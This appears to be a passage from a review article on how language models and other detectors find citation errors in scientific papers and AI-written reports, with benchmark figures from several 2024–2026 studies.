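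Some schemes keep the distinction. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, which labels "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" citations separately. These labels help an editor choose a remedy, but they don't measure severity.

The three-level support scale measures how much of a claim the source supports. Thakur and colleagues did not include contradiction in any of their three definitions. A claim has partial support if the source confirms its number of patients and dose but contradicts its result. A claim with one harmless extra detail gets the same label.

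A label for partial support also needs a clear boundary. *SemanticCite* illustrates its four labels with invented examples, and in three of them the author makes the same kind of mistake by turning a qualified finding into an unqualified one:

| Citing claim | What the source reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk. | Reductions of up to 50% in some studies, with varying results | Partially supported |
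| Coffee cures cancer. | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive | Unsupported |
| Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis. | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and existing deficiency | Uncertain |

The last label is the most surprising because the source nearly contradicts the claim. A treatment whose effectiveness varies is unlikely to prevent every case. A checker who learned the scheme from these examples would have trouble predicting the label for another exaggerated claim.

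Another solution is to avoid partial support by splitting text into single claims before checking them. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing system that does this. Splitting can't help with "all online social media", a single claim that is broader than its source supports.

### Strict entailment and accepted paraphrase

Entailment treats additions and omissions differently. If a source *S* entails both *A* and *B*, it also entails *A* alone, so an author can leave out *B* without penalty. But if the author adds a detail *C* that *S* doesn't entail, then *S* doesn't entail "*A* and *C*", even if *C* is trivial.

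Auditors care more about whether the addition or omission changes the message. Take an invented passage: "Over 12 weeks, blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in the men who took the drug and by 4 mmHg in the men who took a placebo." Two authors cite it:

| Citing claim | Strict entailment | Likely view of an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| In older men, the drug lowered blood pressure no more than a placebo did. | Fails, because the passage doesn't mention age | Acceptable if the men's ages fit the description elsewhere in the paper |
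| Blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in men who took the drug. | Passes | Misleading, because it omits the placebo result |

If both sentences appeared in one article, the detector would be too strict on the first and too lenient on the second. Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this. With a lower threshold, the first sentence might pass, but the second would still pass too. A higher threshold would reject the second only if it scored lower than many sound paraphrases.

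Omitting a restriction, unlike omitting a separate finding, makes entailment fail. "Blood pressure fell" is a stronger claim than "Blood pressure fell in men", so a source that supports only the second does not entail the first. Auditors often accept the omission when the context makes the restriction obvious or the author is only summarising a field. They also accept loose background statements, such as the one about a long debate among psychiatrists.

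Real detectors are rarely this strict, because they learn from human labels. Rashkin and colleagues' standard, for example, allows arithmetic and ordinary background knowledge. But He and colleagues describe several ways in which a detector can still reject a faithful citation. It may check the citing author's own words against the source, or treat a fair generalisation as unsupported. Models also sometimes fail to connect a phrase such as "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report" with the paper they were given, even when the prompt explains the connection.

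Their remedy is to rewrite the claim before searching for evidence. A language model first keeps only the part that the citation marker covers and removes the citing author's own additions, such as examples, comparisons and generalisations. It then makes the study the subject of the sentence and joins the remaining statements with "and". The first step could hide the error that an auditor is looking for. If the model treats "on all online social media" as the citing author's own generalisation and removes it, the rest of the claim matches the source and the citation passes.

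Developers who evaluate AI-written text also set different standards for partial support. The citation precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, accepts a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. At TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues gave half a point to a citation that gave only partial support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as a hallucination if the material given to the agent supports it only in part.

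### Citations for credit, background and reasoning

Authors cite for reasons other than supporting a claim. *SemanticCite* distinguishes six citation functions, including background, method and motivation. When Sarol and colleagues write that they used the annotation tool brat, they cite the 2012 paper that introduced it. The citation is proper because it credits the tool's developers, but a strict detector would flag it because that paper can't entail a statement about what another team did years later.

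Background citations can be too vague to check. In one example collected by Liu and colleagues, a sentence about how new developments affect human health cites a study of geopolymer concrete after the word "technology". They class this as an overgeneralisation and comment that almost any paper on technological development would fit. An auditor using the Sarol categories could reasonably choose "irrelevant" or "unclear target" instead.

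*SemanticCite* avoids such cases by selecting citations with specific claims and leaving out brief mentions. This makes the labels more meaningful, but a detector that does well on the selected citations may raise many useless flags when an editor runs it on every citation in an article.

AI-written answers contain fewer citations for credit, but they also contain sentences that should not need a source. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked annotators where the statements in four language models' answers came from. The annotators traced 87.0% to the retrieved passages, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. The other 9.3%, such as the results of calculations, came from earlier parts of the answer. A checker that requires a citation for every sentence would penalise even a correct calculation.

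Xu and colleagues argue that NLI is a poor measure of citation quality for other reasons too. A science-fiction film script that explains inertia correctly can get the full score for support, although a physics book would be a better source. A partly supportive citation can get the lowest precision score even if the system had no better source available.

To test their argument, the researchers had annotators edit the citations in 1,200 answers and rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5. On the 1,000 answers in the test set, a standard NLI metric had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings for single statements. A support check by GPT-4o reached 0.61, and the researchers' own metric, which also used GPT-4o but with the question and all retrieved passages as input, reached 0.73. The researchers told annotators to consider redundancy and missing evidence, and the annotators' edits included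 adding more credible sources, so even an error-free test of support alone would correlate imperfectly with the ratings. The result shows that support and citation quality differ, but it is weak evidence of how well NLI measures support.

### Different sources and different mistakes

An auditor usually has the whole cited paper, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models ten fixed-length passages per question. Checking an answer against the passage that produced it can show whether the answer is faithful to that passage, but not whether the passage misrepresents the document it came from.

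Motetti and colleagues' system first compares each claim with summaries of the cited documents and consults the full text only if the claim seems unsupported. This second check can confirm a sound claim whose evidence is missing from the summary, which reduces false alarms. But it can't catch an unsupported claim that agrees with a misleading summary, because the system never compares that claim with the full text.

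The mix of errors also differs. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. In each system, several AI agents search the web, summarise what they find and pass notes to a main agent that writes the report. A language model compared sampled sentences with the material each agent had received and sorted the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the material doesn't fully support the sentence.
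- **Uncited input:** the agent relied on notes that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the notes had citations, but the agent left them out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent included some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The exact shares are uncertain because people's final labels for 50 sentences from the same system matched the model's labels only 76% of the time.

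A conventional audit would give different results for these reports. Auditors sample references or citations, so a sentence without a citation can't enter the sample. A sentence with insufficient citations would look unsubstantiated, even though the system had the missing source and the writer only needed to add it. Human authors also lose track of their sources while writing, but an auditor can't check their notes to see whether that happened.

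Some citation errors made by AI agents resemble errors in published articles. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine and named the right trial, but attached the identifier of an ophthalmology study. Liu and colleagues found a paper on moth pheromones cited in support of a statement about organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that resolves article identifiers had led thousands of unrelated studies to cite that paper. Both errors fall into the audit category "irrelevant", although the author may have understood the science.

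### How often citations in AI-written answers support their claims

SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers from language models, found that sources with valid links did not always fully support the answers citing them, even when the model had retrieved those sources. Earlier evaluations had found fabricated citations and errors in genuine references, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation. Researchers have since measured the same gap between valid links and full support in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations.

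Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models on a pool of 130 research questions. A program extracted each citation and the sentence it belonged to, then fetched the cited page. The researchers checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the 14 models:

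| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts have support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More searching lowered the support rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

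An auditor would probably have found higher support rates. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not meant it to cover. It also scored each pair of sentence and source separately, so a sentence that needed two sources together could fail against each one. Contradicted, absent and uncertain facts all scored zero. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, a small number for so many subjects.

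Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark built from tasks people had given the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

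Differences in the rule for a pass could produce a spread this wide even if the citations were identical. The Sarol corpus shows how much the rule can matter:

| Rule | Citations that fail | Support rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only accurate citations pass | 1,200 | 60.8% |
| Indirect citations also pass | 1,118 | 63.5% |
| Citations with an unclear target also pass | 701 | 77.1% |
| All minor errors pass | 552 | 82.0% |
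| Unsubstantiated claims also pass | 309 | 89.9% |
| Only contradictions fail | 92 | 97.0% |

Comparisons between AI systems and human authors need the same care. Jeong checked 4,863 citations that AI agents had attached to answers about unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% did not lead to a real paper, but a language model rated 15.9% of the rest as not supporting their claims. A model from a different family put the figure at 10.6%. Both models were given only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected claims that are supported elsewhere in the paper, and medical experts have not yet checked the ratings.

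These rates are slightly below the 16.9% of quotations that were incorrect in the medical audits, but they don't necessarily show that the agents cite as accurately as human authors. The audit figure includes minor errors, while Jeong describes the agents' failures as citations to the wrong paper. If the judges let small distortions pass, it is fairer to compare the agents' rates with the audits' 8.0% for major errors, and the agents did worse than that.

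## Testing detectors on errors found in published papers

Detectors do much worse on citation errors in published papers than on standard benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested the same models on 222 citations from the audit by Smith and Cumberledge and on SciFact, a benchmark of short biomedical claims that researchers derived from citing sentences and checked against abstracts. When models had only the source's abstract and no special training, the best macro F1 was 0.85 on SciFact and 0.37 on the audited citations. The best F1 for wrong citations alone fell from 0.86 to 0.17.

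Part of this drop comes from the labels, since the team counted partly substantiated citations as contradictions. But other researchers, using different data and labels, have also found low scores on natural errors. In several of their tests, a model judged the same citations with different evidence, which helps to separate failures to find the right passage from failures to judge it.

### Early results on the Sarol corpus

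In 2024, Sarol and colleagues built a pipeline that treated the sentence with the citation marker as the citing claim. They had also trained a model to pick out other sentences that belonged to the claim, but using the marked sentence alone worked slightly better. BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, selected 60 sentences from the cited article. A second model reranked these and kept the best 5, 10 or 20. The fine-tuned MultiVerS model then labelled the citation accurate, not accurate or irrelevant.

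The team also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in February 2024. The prompt contained definitions of the three labels, four worked examples and the best five sentences from the source.

| Model and evidence | F1, accurate | F1, not accurate | F1, irrelevant | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiVerS, title and abstract | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| MultiVerS, best 5 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
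| MultiVerS, best 20 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, best 5 sentences | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, best 5 sentences | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

GPT-4 has the highest accuracy but finds almost no distorted citations. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the full corpus, a checker that passed every citation would be right about 64% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4 and more often than MultiVerS. Its macro F1 would be only 0.26, lower than either model's, so both models have some ability to detect errors.

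GPT-4's approval was only weak evidence that a citation was accurate. The model approved 90% of the accurate citations and had an F1 of 0.80, which implies a precision of about 72%. So more than a quarter of the citations it approved were wrong, compared with a little over a third of all citations in the corpus.

Later in 2024, Zhang and Abernethy found the opposite tendency in models from the same family. They tested the models on 250 pairs of a statement and its cited source, taken from journal articles in fields from medicine to engineering. Given the title and abstract, GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the unsubstantiated statements but only 14% of the fully substantiated ones. It usually labelled the remaining fully substantiated statements as partially substantiated. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same label to a statement that mentioned copper as an example of a catalyst, because the cited article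 on a class of compounds called Grignard reagents never mentioned copper.

The labels may explain some of the difference. A model could label a doubtful citation "partially substantiated" in one study, but had to choose between "accurate" and "not accurate" in the other. The errors probably differed too. GPT-4o labelled 90% of the unsubstantiated statements correctly when given only the source's title. Many of these errors were probably obvious mismatches of topic, since a title can show that a source is about something else but not that an author has exaggerated its results. Because of these differences between studies, a model that looks strict in one test may be lenient in another.

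Models built for SciFact did not transfer to this dataset. When Zhang and Abernethy ran several of them on the abstracts, the models labelled all 250 pairs "not enough information".

### How much better evidence helps

The 2024 pipeline retrieved evidence poorly. With the marked sentence as the query, the five top-ranked sentences included 28% of those the annotators had chosen as evidence. The top 20 included 53%, so MultiVerS often had to classify a citation without the passage the annotators had relied on.

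To see how much this mattered, Sarol and colleagues gave MultiVerS the annotators' own evidence passages. Researchers call these gold evidence. Macro F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.75, which suggests that better retrieval would solve much of the problem. But the gains in the three classes were very uneven:

| Class | Best 20 retrieved sentences | Gold evidence | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
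| Not accurate | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Macro F1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

Almost three quarters of the total gain comes from the irrelevant citations, for which the annotators had recorded that the source contained no relevant evidence. A model that receives no evidence can learn that this usually means "irrelevant", without comparing the claim with anything. A detector in real use would not have this clue, because someone would first have to read the article and find nothing relevant.

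But missing evidence can't be the only signal. The annotators also recorded no clear evidence for citations with an unclear target, which count as "not accurate" and are almost twice as common. If a model labelled every citation from both groups "irrelevant", its F1 for that class would be about 0.51. MultiVerS must have used some other signal to separate the groups, perhaps the wording of the citing sentence or how the annotators filled in the evidence field.

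The other two classes better show what retrieval can contribute. Gold evidence improved their F1 by about 0.1, but the score for inaccurate citations was only 0.52. That score rose to 0.57 when Sarol and colleagues also supplied the exact words that the annotators had marked as the citing claim. Even when given the right claim and passage, this model often failed to detect that they disagreed.

The team also found that MultiVerS classified 63% of citations correctly when at least one gold sentence was retrieved, and 51% when none was. This difference may overstate the effect of retrieval, because the second group includes every citation that has no gold evidence, and all of those are errors.

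### The whole paper or a few sentences

Models with long context windows can read the entire source, which seems to make retrieval unnecessary. In 2025, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and three other models on the same corpus. They compared two methods:

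- **Whole paper:** the model received the citation, the paragraph around it and the full text of the cited article.
- **Three steps:** a program extracted the citing sentence, two retrieval models selected the five most relevant sentences from the article, and the language model judged the citation from those.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an accuracy of 69% whether it was given the whole paper or five sentences. But it found only 55 of the 220 wrong citations with the whole paper, and 113 with five sentences.

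If accuracy here means the share of citations correctly sorted into right and wrong, the three-step method must also have raised about 58 more false alarms, or its accuracy would have been higher. The table estimates the full results by assuming that the test set had about 600 citations, because 220 errors in 600 citations would match the error rate in the corpus.

| | Whole paper | Three steps |
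|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong citations flagged | 55 | 113 |
| Wrong citations passed | 165 | 107 |
| Sound citations flagged (estimate) | 21 | 79 |
| Precision (estimate) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| F1 for wrong citations (estimate) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The shorter input made the model stricter. About half of its additional flags were right, which is better than chance, since only about 31% of the citations that passed the whole-paper check were wrong. An editor with time to check twice as many flags would benefit from the three-step method. Sarol and colleagues then applied the method to 2,898 other citations and flagged 34% of them, a figure that includes false alarms and leaves out errors the method missed.

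Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba. Its F1 for wrong citations was 0.11 when given the full text and 0.20 when given only the abstract and the ten sentences most similar to the citing sentence. This may be because a long article contains many statements related to a claim, and a model may accept one that doesn't quite support it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

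Some developers still give the model the whole source. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.1 picks out a paper's most important statements that rely on citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares each statement with the PDF of the cited paper and chooses among five verdicts, including "weakly supported" and "partially supported". A newer model with more detailed labels may do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but the 2025 result is a good reason to test such a system on audited citations before trusting it when it says a citation is supported.

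### Rewriting the claim before the search

He and colleagues thought that retrieval often failed because the citing sentence made a poor query. They call their rewriting method claim normalization. GPT-5-mini applies its steps in order, as in this invented example:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | With library budgets shrinking, open access matters more than ever. Smith (2015) showed that free articles attract more downloads and earlier citations than paywalled ones, which our interviews confirm. |
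| Keep only what the citation covers | Smith (2015) showed that free articles attract more downloads and earlier citations than paywalled ones. |
| Make the study the subject | The study showed that free articles attract more downloads and earlier citations than paywalled ones. |
| State each proposition and join them with "and" | The study showed that free articles attract more downloads than paywalled ones and that free articles attract earlier citations than paywalled ones. |

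Each step solves a different search problem. A search with the original sentence could return passages about budgets or interviews. Smith's article is also unlikely to refer to its own findings as "Smith (2015)". And if the two findings stay in one query, the search may return many passages about downloads and none about when the citations arrived.

GPT-5-mini then receives the rewritten claim and every sentence of the cited article, and selects up to ten sentences that support the claim or bear on it. Language models sometimes shorten or paraphrase text they are asked to copy, so a program matches each selected sentence to one in the article. It discards the sentences it can't match, which are fewer than 0.1%. A classifier then labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

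The researchers drew their 1,444 citations from 957 pairs of citing and cited articles, giving priority to the most cited works. The annotators labelled each citation, rewrote its claim by hand and selected evidence, about seven sentences on average. The researchers used 1,154 citations for training, 146 for validation and 144 for testing.

They tested 18 classifiers. Nine were encoders fine-tuned on the training citations, and nine were language models given instructions but no examples. The table shows the macro F1 of some of them in their best set-up without rewriting, in their best automated set-up with rewriting, and with the claims and evidence the annotators prepared.

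| Classifier | Without rewriting | With rewriting | Annotators' claims and evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of nine encoders | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Longformer-large, the best encoder | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mean of nine language models | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
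| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Every classifier improved, and half of the 18 did at least as well with the automated inputs as with the annotators' inputs. The best score with automated inputs was 0.69. GPT-5-mini reached it but may have had an advantage, because it had also rewritten the claims and chosen the evidence. However, GPT-5-nano reached the same score, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close.

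The choice of classifier still matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly even when people had selected the evidence for it, and most of the fine-tuned encoders outperformed Claude Haiku 4.5. He and colleagues regard the language models' scores as conservative because the models might have done better with worked examples.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards rewriting. For each classifier, the table gives the best of three set-ups without rewriting and the best of seven with it, and the researchers picked the best ones using the same 144 citations they used for the final scores. The best of seven scores will tend to be higher than the best of three by luck alone. The test set is also small, so a classifier that is right about 70% of the time has a 95% margin of error of between seven and eight percentage points. The margin for macro F1 is probably wider, because most of the citations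 are accurate and two of the three class scores depend on the remaining few.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole improvement. All 18 classifiers did best with evidence that GPT-5-mini had found using the rewritten claim. They all judged the same citations, so their results aren't independent, but the difference is also large when averaged over many setups.

### Better evidence or a clearer claim

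Rewriting could help by improving the search or by giving the classifier a clearer claim to judge. He and colleagues separated these effects by combining three versions of the claim with six kinds of evidence and running every classifier on all 18 combinations. The averages for the encoders were:

| Evidence | Share of annotators' sentences found | Mean macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract of the source | Not measured | 0.444 |
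| BM25 and reranking, original claim | 38% | 0.425 |
| BM25 and reranking, rewritten claim | 45% | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini, original claim | 50% | 0.439 |
| GPT-5-mini, rewritten claim | 64% | 0.551 |
| Annotators' own selection | 100% | 0.550 |

The wording of the claim affected the classifier less than the evidence did. Averaged over six kinds of evidence, the encoders scored 0.449 with the original claim, 0.468 with the automatic rewrite and 0.503 with the version written by annotators. The researchers' measure of effect size was nearly four times as large for evidence as for wording with encoders, and about 11 times as large with language models. Language models did no better with the automatic rewrite than with the original, perhaps because they can already identify which part of a sentence the citation covers.

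These results support the view that poor evidence limited the earlier pipelines, but scores did not rise steadily as retrieval improved. They hardly changed when the share of the annotators' sentences in the evidence rose from 38% to 50%, jumped at 64%, and stayed the same at 100%. He and colleagues suggest that evidence has to reach a certain quality before it helps, and that this threshold varies by task.

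Another possibility is that GPT-5-mini partly classified the citations while retrieving evidence. If it returned only one or two sentences for an unrelated citation and ten for a sound one, a classifier could learn to tell them apart from the number alone. Unlike the gold evidence in the Sarol corpus, this clue would be available in practice because the system produces it without human help. But the verdict would then depend partly on the retrieval model, whose mistakes would be hard for the classifier to correct. Giving each classifier the same number of sentences for every citation would show how much the number affects the results.

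The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which found that macro F1 with evidence from the rewritten claims was within 0.025 of macro F1 with the annotators' evidence. The sample was 45 trained encoders (nine models with five training runs each). The test therefore gives reason to expect the same result from a similar encoder on these 144 citations, but it is much weaker evidence about other citations, especially in another field.

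The method costs between $0.011 and $0.012 per citation, or up to about $122 for 10,000 citations. The search accounts for about $0.01 per citation because GPT-5-mini has to read the whole article, so a better classifier adds little to the total cost.

### Abstracts and full text as evidence

An abstract is short and easy to obtain, and it states the findings that authors cite most often, but it leaves out most of the details. Whether full text improves a detector's verdicts seems to depend on how the detector selects passages from it.

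In the 2024 test by Sarol and colleagues, replacing the abstract with 20 retrieved sentences raised macro F1 from 0.43 to 0.52. Most of the improvement came from irrelevant citations, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.42. This makes sense because a claim about a detail in the methods section can look irrelevant to someone who has read only the abstract. But the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

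Zhang and Abernethy also got mixed results when they added three excerpts to the abstract. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 50% to 59% for GPT-4o, but fell from 56% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The excerpts mainly helped the two stronger models recognise sound citations. With excerpts, GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified 63% of the fully substantiated statements, up from 40%, but its accuracy on unsubstantiated ones fell from 89% to 84%.

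The findings of Huang and colleagues are easy to misread. Their abstract describes the best way to add full text as "based on using the source abstract", which sounds as if the abstract alone had won. In fact, they started with the abstract and added the ten sentences from the article that were most similar to it. They compared this with the abstract alone and with the abstract plus the ten sentences most similar to the citing sentence, using two language models that they had fine-tuned on the audited citations:

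| Model and input | F1, wrong citations | F1, impossible to substantiate | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, abstract alone | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, plus sentences like the abstract | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, plus sentences like the citing sentence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstract alone | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plus sentences like the abstract | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
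| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plus sentences like the citing sentence | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Sentences resembling the abstract were more useful overall than sentences resembling the claim, which seems strange because they mostly repeat what the model already has. The scores by class show that sentences chosen for their similarity to the claim did slightly better on wrong citations in both models. They did worse overall because of claims that no source could substantiate, such as a statement about what the citing authors did. Passages that share words with such a claim may make it look as if the source could support it.

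The two models' results also differ on whether any added text helps. If the 222 citations contain the same proportion of errors as those in the original audit, only about 27 are wrong, so a few changed verdicts could reverse the ranking of the inputs. The study is too small to show that one input is better than another for finding errors.

The study also gives little reason to prefer large models for this task. SciBERT, a much smaller encoder trained on scientific text, had a macro F1 of 0.50 with abstracts and 0.53 with the additional sentences, and beat both fine-tuned language models on either input. Its F1 of 0.29 for wrong citations was the highest reported.

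The results of He and colleagues conflict with these findings less than their strong support for full text might suggest. Passages they found using the original citing sentence also worked no better than the abstract. Only passages chosen by people, or by GPT-5-mini using a rewritten claim, were clearly better. Huang and colleagues selected sentences by their similarity to the original citing sentence, which they changed only by removing material that belonged to other references, so their search may have been too weak to benefit from full text.

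Often the full text of a cited paper isn't available. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that looks for free copies of every cited paper. It found 571 of 992, or 58%. The rate was 86% in computer science but 35% in biomedicine, the field with the most citation audits. Reviewers who tried the tool found that for some paywalled papers it had retrieved only the free first pages and then reported that the source did not support the claim. A detector that reads only the abstract or part of a paper should tell the user what it has read.

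### Results from newer models

Mocan and colleagues also tested several models from 2026 on 100 citations from the Sarol corpus. Each model judged the citations twice, once with the passages the annotators had marked and once with the three best passages found by the tool's retrieval models.

| Model | Annotators' passages | Three retrieved passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano, high reasoning effort | 65% | 58% |
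| GPT-5.4-mini, medium effort | 62% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, low effort | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, medium effort | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, high effort | 72% | 62% |

All of these models were still less accurate with the retrieved passages, GPT-5.6-terra by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this gap may again come from citations with no annotated evidence, which made up 15 of the 80 citations from the corpus in a related test. More reasoning effort didn't clearly help GPT-5.6-terra, although differences of a few points mean little with only 100 citations.

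A checker that passes every citation would be about 64% accurate if the sample has the same mix of correct and incorrect citations as the whole corpus. GPT-5.6-terra's best accuracy with retrieved passages was no higher. Mocan and colleagues warn that their scores aren't comparable with published results on the corpus, and they don't report how many of the errors the model caught.

The scoring rule also has a large effect on measured accuracy. The tool can return "partially supported", a label that the three-class version of the corpus doesn't have. In the table, this verdict counts as "supported". When the researchers counted it as "not enough information" instead, the accuracy of GPT-5.6-terra fell from 72% to 32%. The model must therefore have called at least 40 of the 100 citations "partially supported" when the corpus labels them "supported".

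The model often rated citations that oversimplified their source "partially supported," so an editor who ignored that verdict would miss many of the subtle errors. But an editor who investigated every such case would spend much of the time on sound citations. Reviewers who tried the tool on manuscripts complained that small differences in terminology were enough to trigger the verdict, and one reviewer would have accepted about a third of the citations that received it.

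Mocan and colleagues also ran the tool on eight complete manuscripts, and its verdict matched a single annotator's for 71% of 145 citations. In most of the disagreements, the tool again called a sound citation partially supported. The manuscripts contained few unsupported claims, so this test measures false alarms better than missed errors.

A search in December 2026 found no test of the strongest current models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4, on a sizeable set of natural quotation errors. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but mostly on errors that researchers had planted. A better test would be easy to run with the public datasets. Its results should include recall and precision for the wrong citations. Because detectors have often failed at finding the relevant passages, the models or another program should find them during the test, rather than being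 given the annotators' evidence.

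## Misstatements of the source that detectors miss

A detector can receive the right passage and still accept a wrong citation. Liu and colleagues tested eight language models without retrieval, giving them each citing sentence together with the passage that should justify it. The models labeled each citation as correct or as one of nine types of error. Of the 1,453 citations, 504 are correct and 949 are wrong. Some of the errors come from an earlier dataset of distorted citations. Annotators created the rest by turning questions and answers about language-processing papers into correct citing sentences, then altering each sentence to fit one of the error types.

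The models seemed very good at telling whether there was an error, but they often named the wrong type. When they reasoned before answering, macro F1 was 0.92 to 0.97 with all the errors merged into one class, and 0.47 to 0.60 over the ten labels. For the seven models that could also answer without reasoning, doing so lowered the ten-label score by 13 points on average.

| Label | What is wrong with the claim | Citations | F1 with reasoning | F1 without |
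|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No evidence | Nothing in the source supports it | 431 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Numeric error | It contains a wrong number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Opposite | It reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Entity error | It changes a name or other specific detail | 116 | 0.39–0.55 | 0.29–0.49 |
| Tortured phrase | It replaces a standard term with an odd one | 47 | 0.26–0.82 | 0.00–0.55 |
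| Overgeneralisation | It is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 | 0.03–0.33 |
| Over-specific | It is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.00–0.23 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of it | 25 | 0.19–0.43 | 0.06–0.23 |

The other 18 errors fell into a leftover category that the models almost never identified.

A model can score low on an error type in this table and still flag the citations that contain it. For example, a model that labels "all online social media" an entity error instead of an overgeneralisation loses points on both labels. Scores for rare labels also fall quickly when a model overuses them. If a model correctly labelled 20 of the 25 partial-evidence errors but gave the same label to 60 other citations, its F1 for that label would be 0.38.

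The merged scores conflict with the scores in the table. Merging the error types doesn't change which citations a model calls correct, and F1 for correct citations was at most 0.86. Even with a perfect F1 for the errors, macro F1 could be no higher than 0.93, so one of the two sets of figures must be wrong. If the table is right, and each model had about as many missed errors as false alarms, the merged macro F1 would be between 0.83 and 0.89. On the same assumptions, GPT-6.1-sol would have missed about 90 wrong citations. It scored 0.99 on "no evidence", so nearly all of those 90 would be subtler errors, about one in six of the 518.

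### Why planted errors are easier to catch

Even these lower estimates are far above 0.29, the best F1 that Huang and colleagues report for wrong citations in published papers. The design of the test explains much of the gap. The models didn't have to find the passage, and the prompt defined every type of error for them. In nearly half of the wrong citations, the passage gave no support at all. In many of the others, an annotator with the passage open had changed a detail in a correct sentence. A single change stands out when everything else matches, whereas an author who misremembers a paper may get several things slightly wrong at once.

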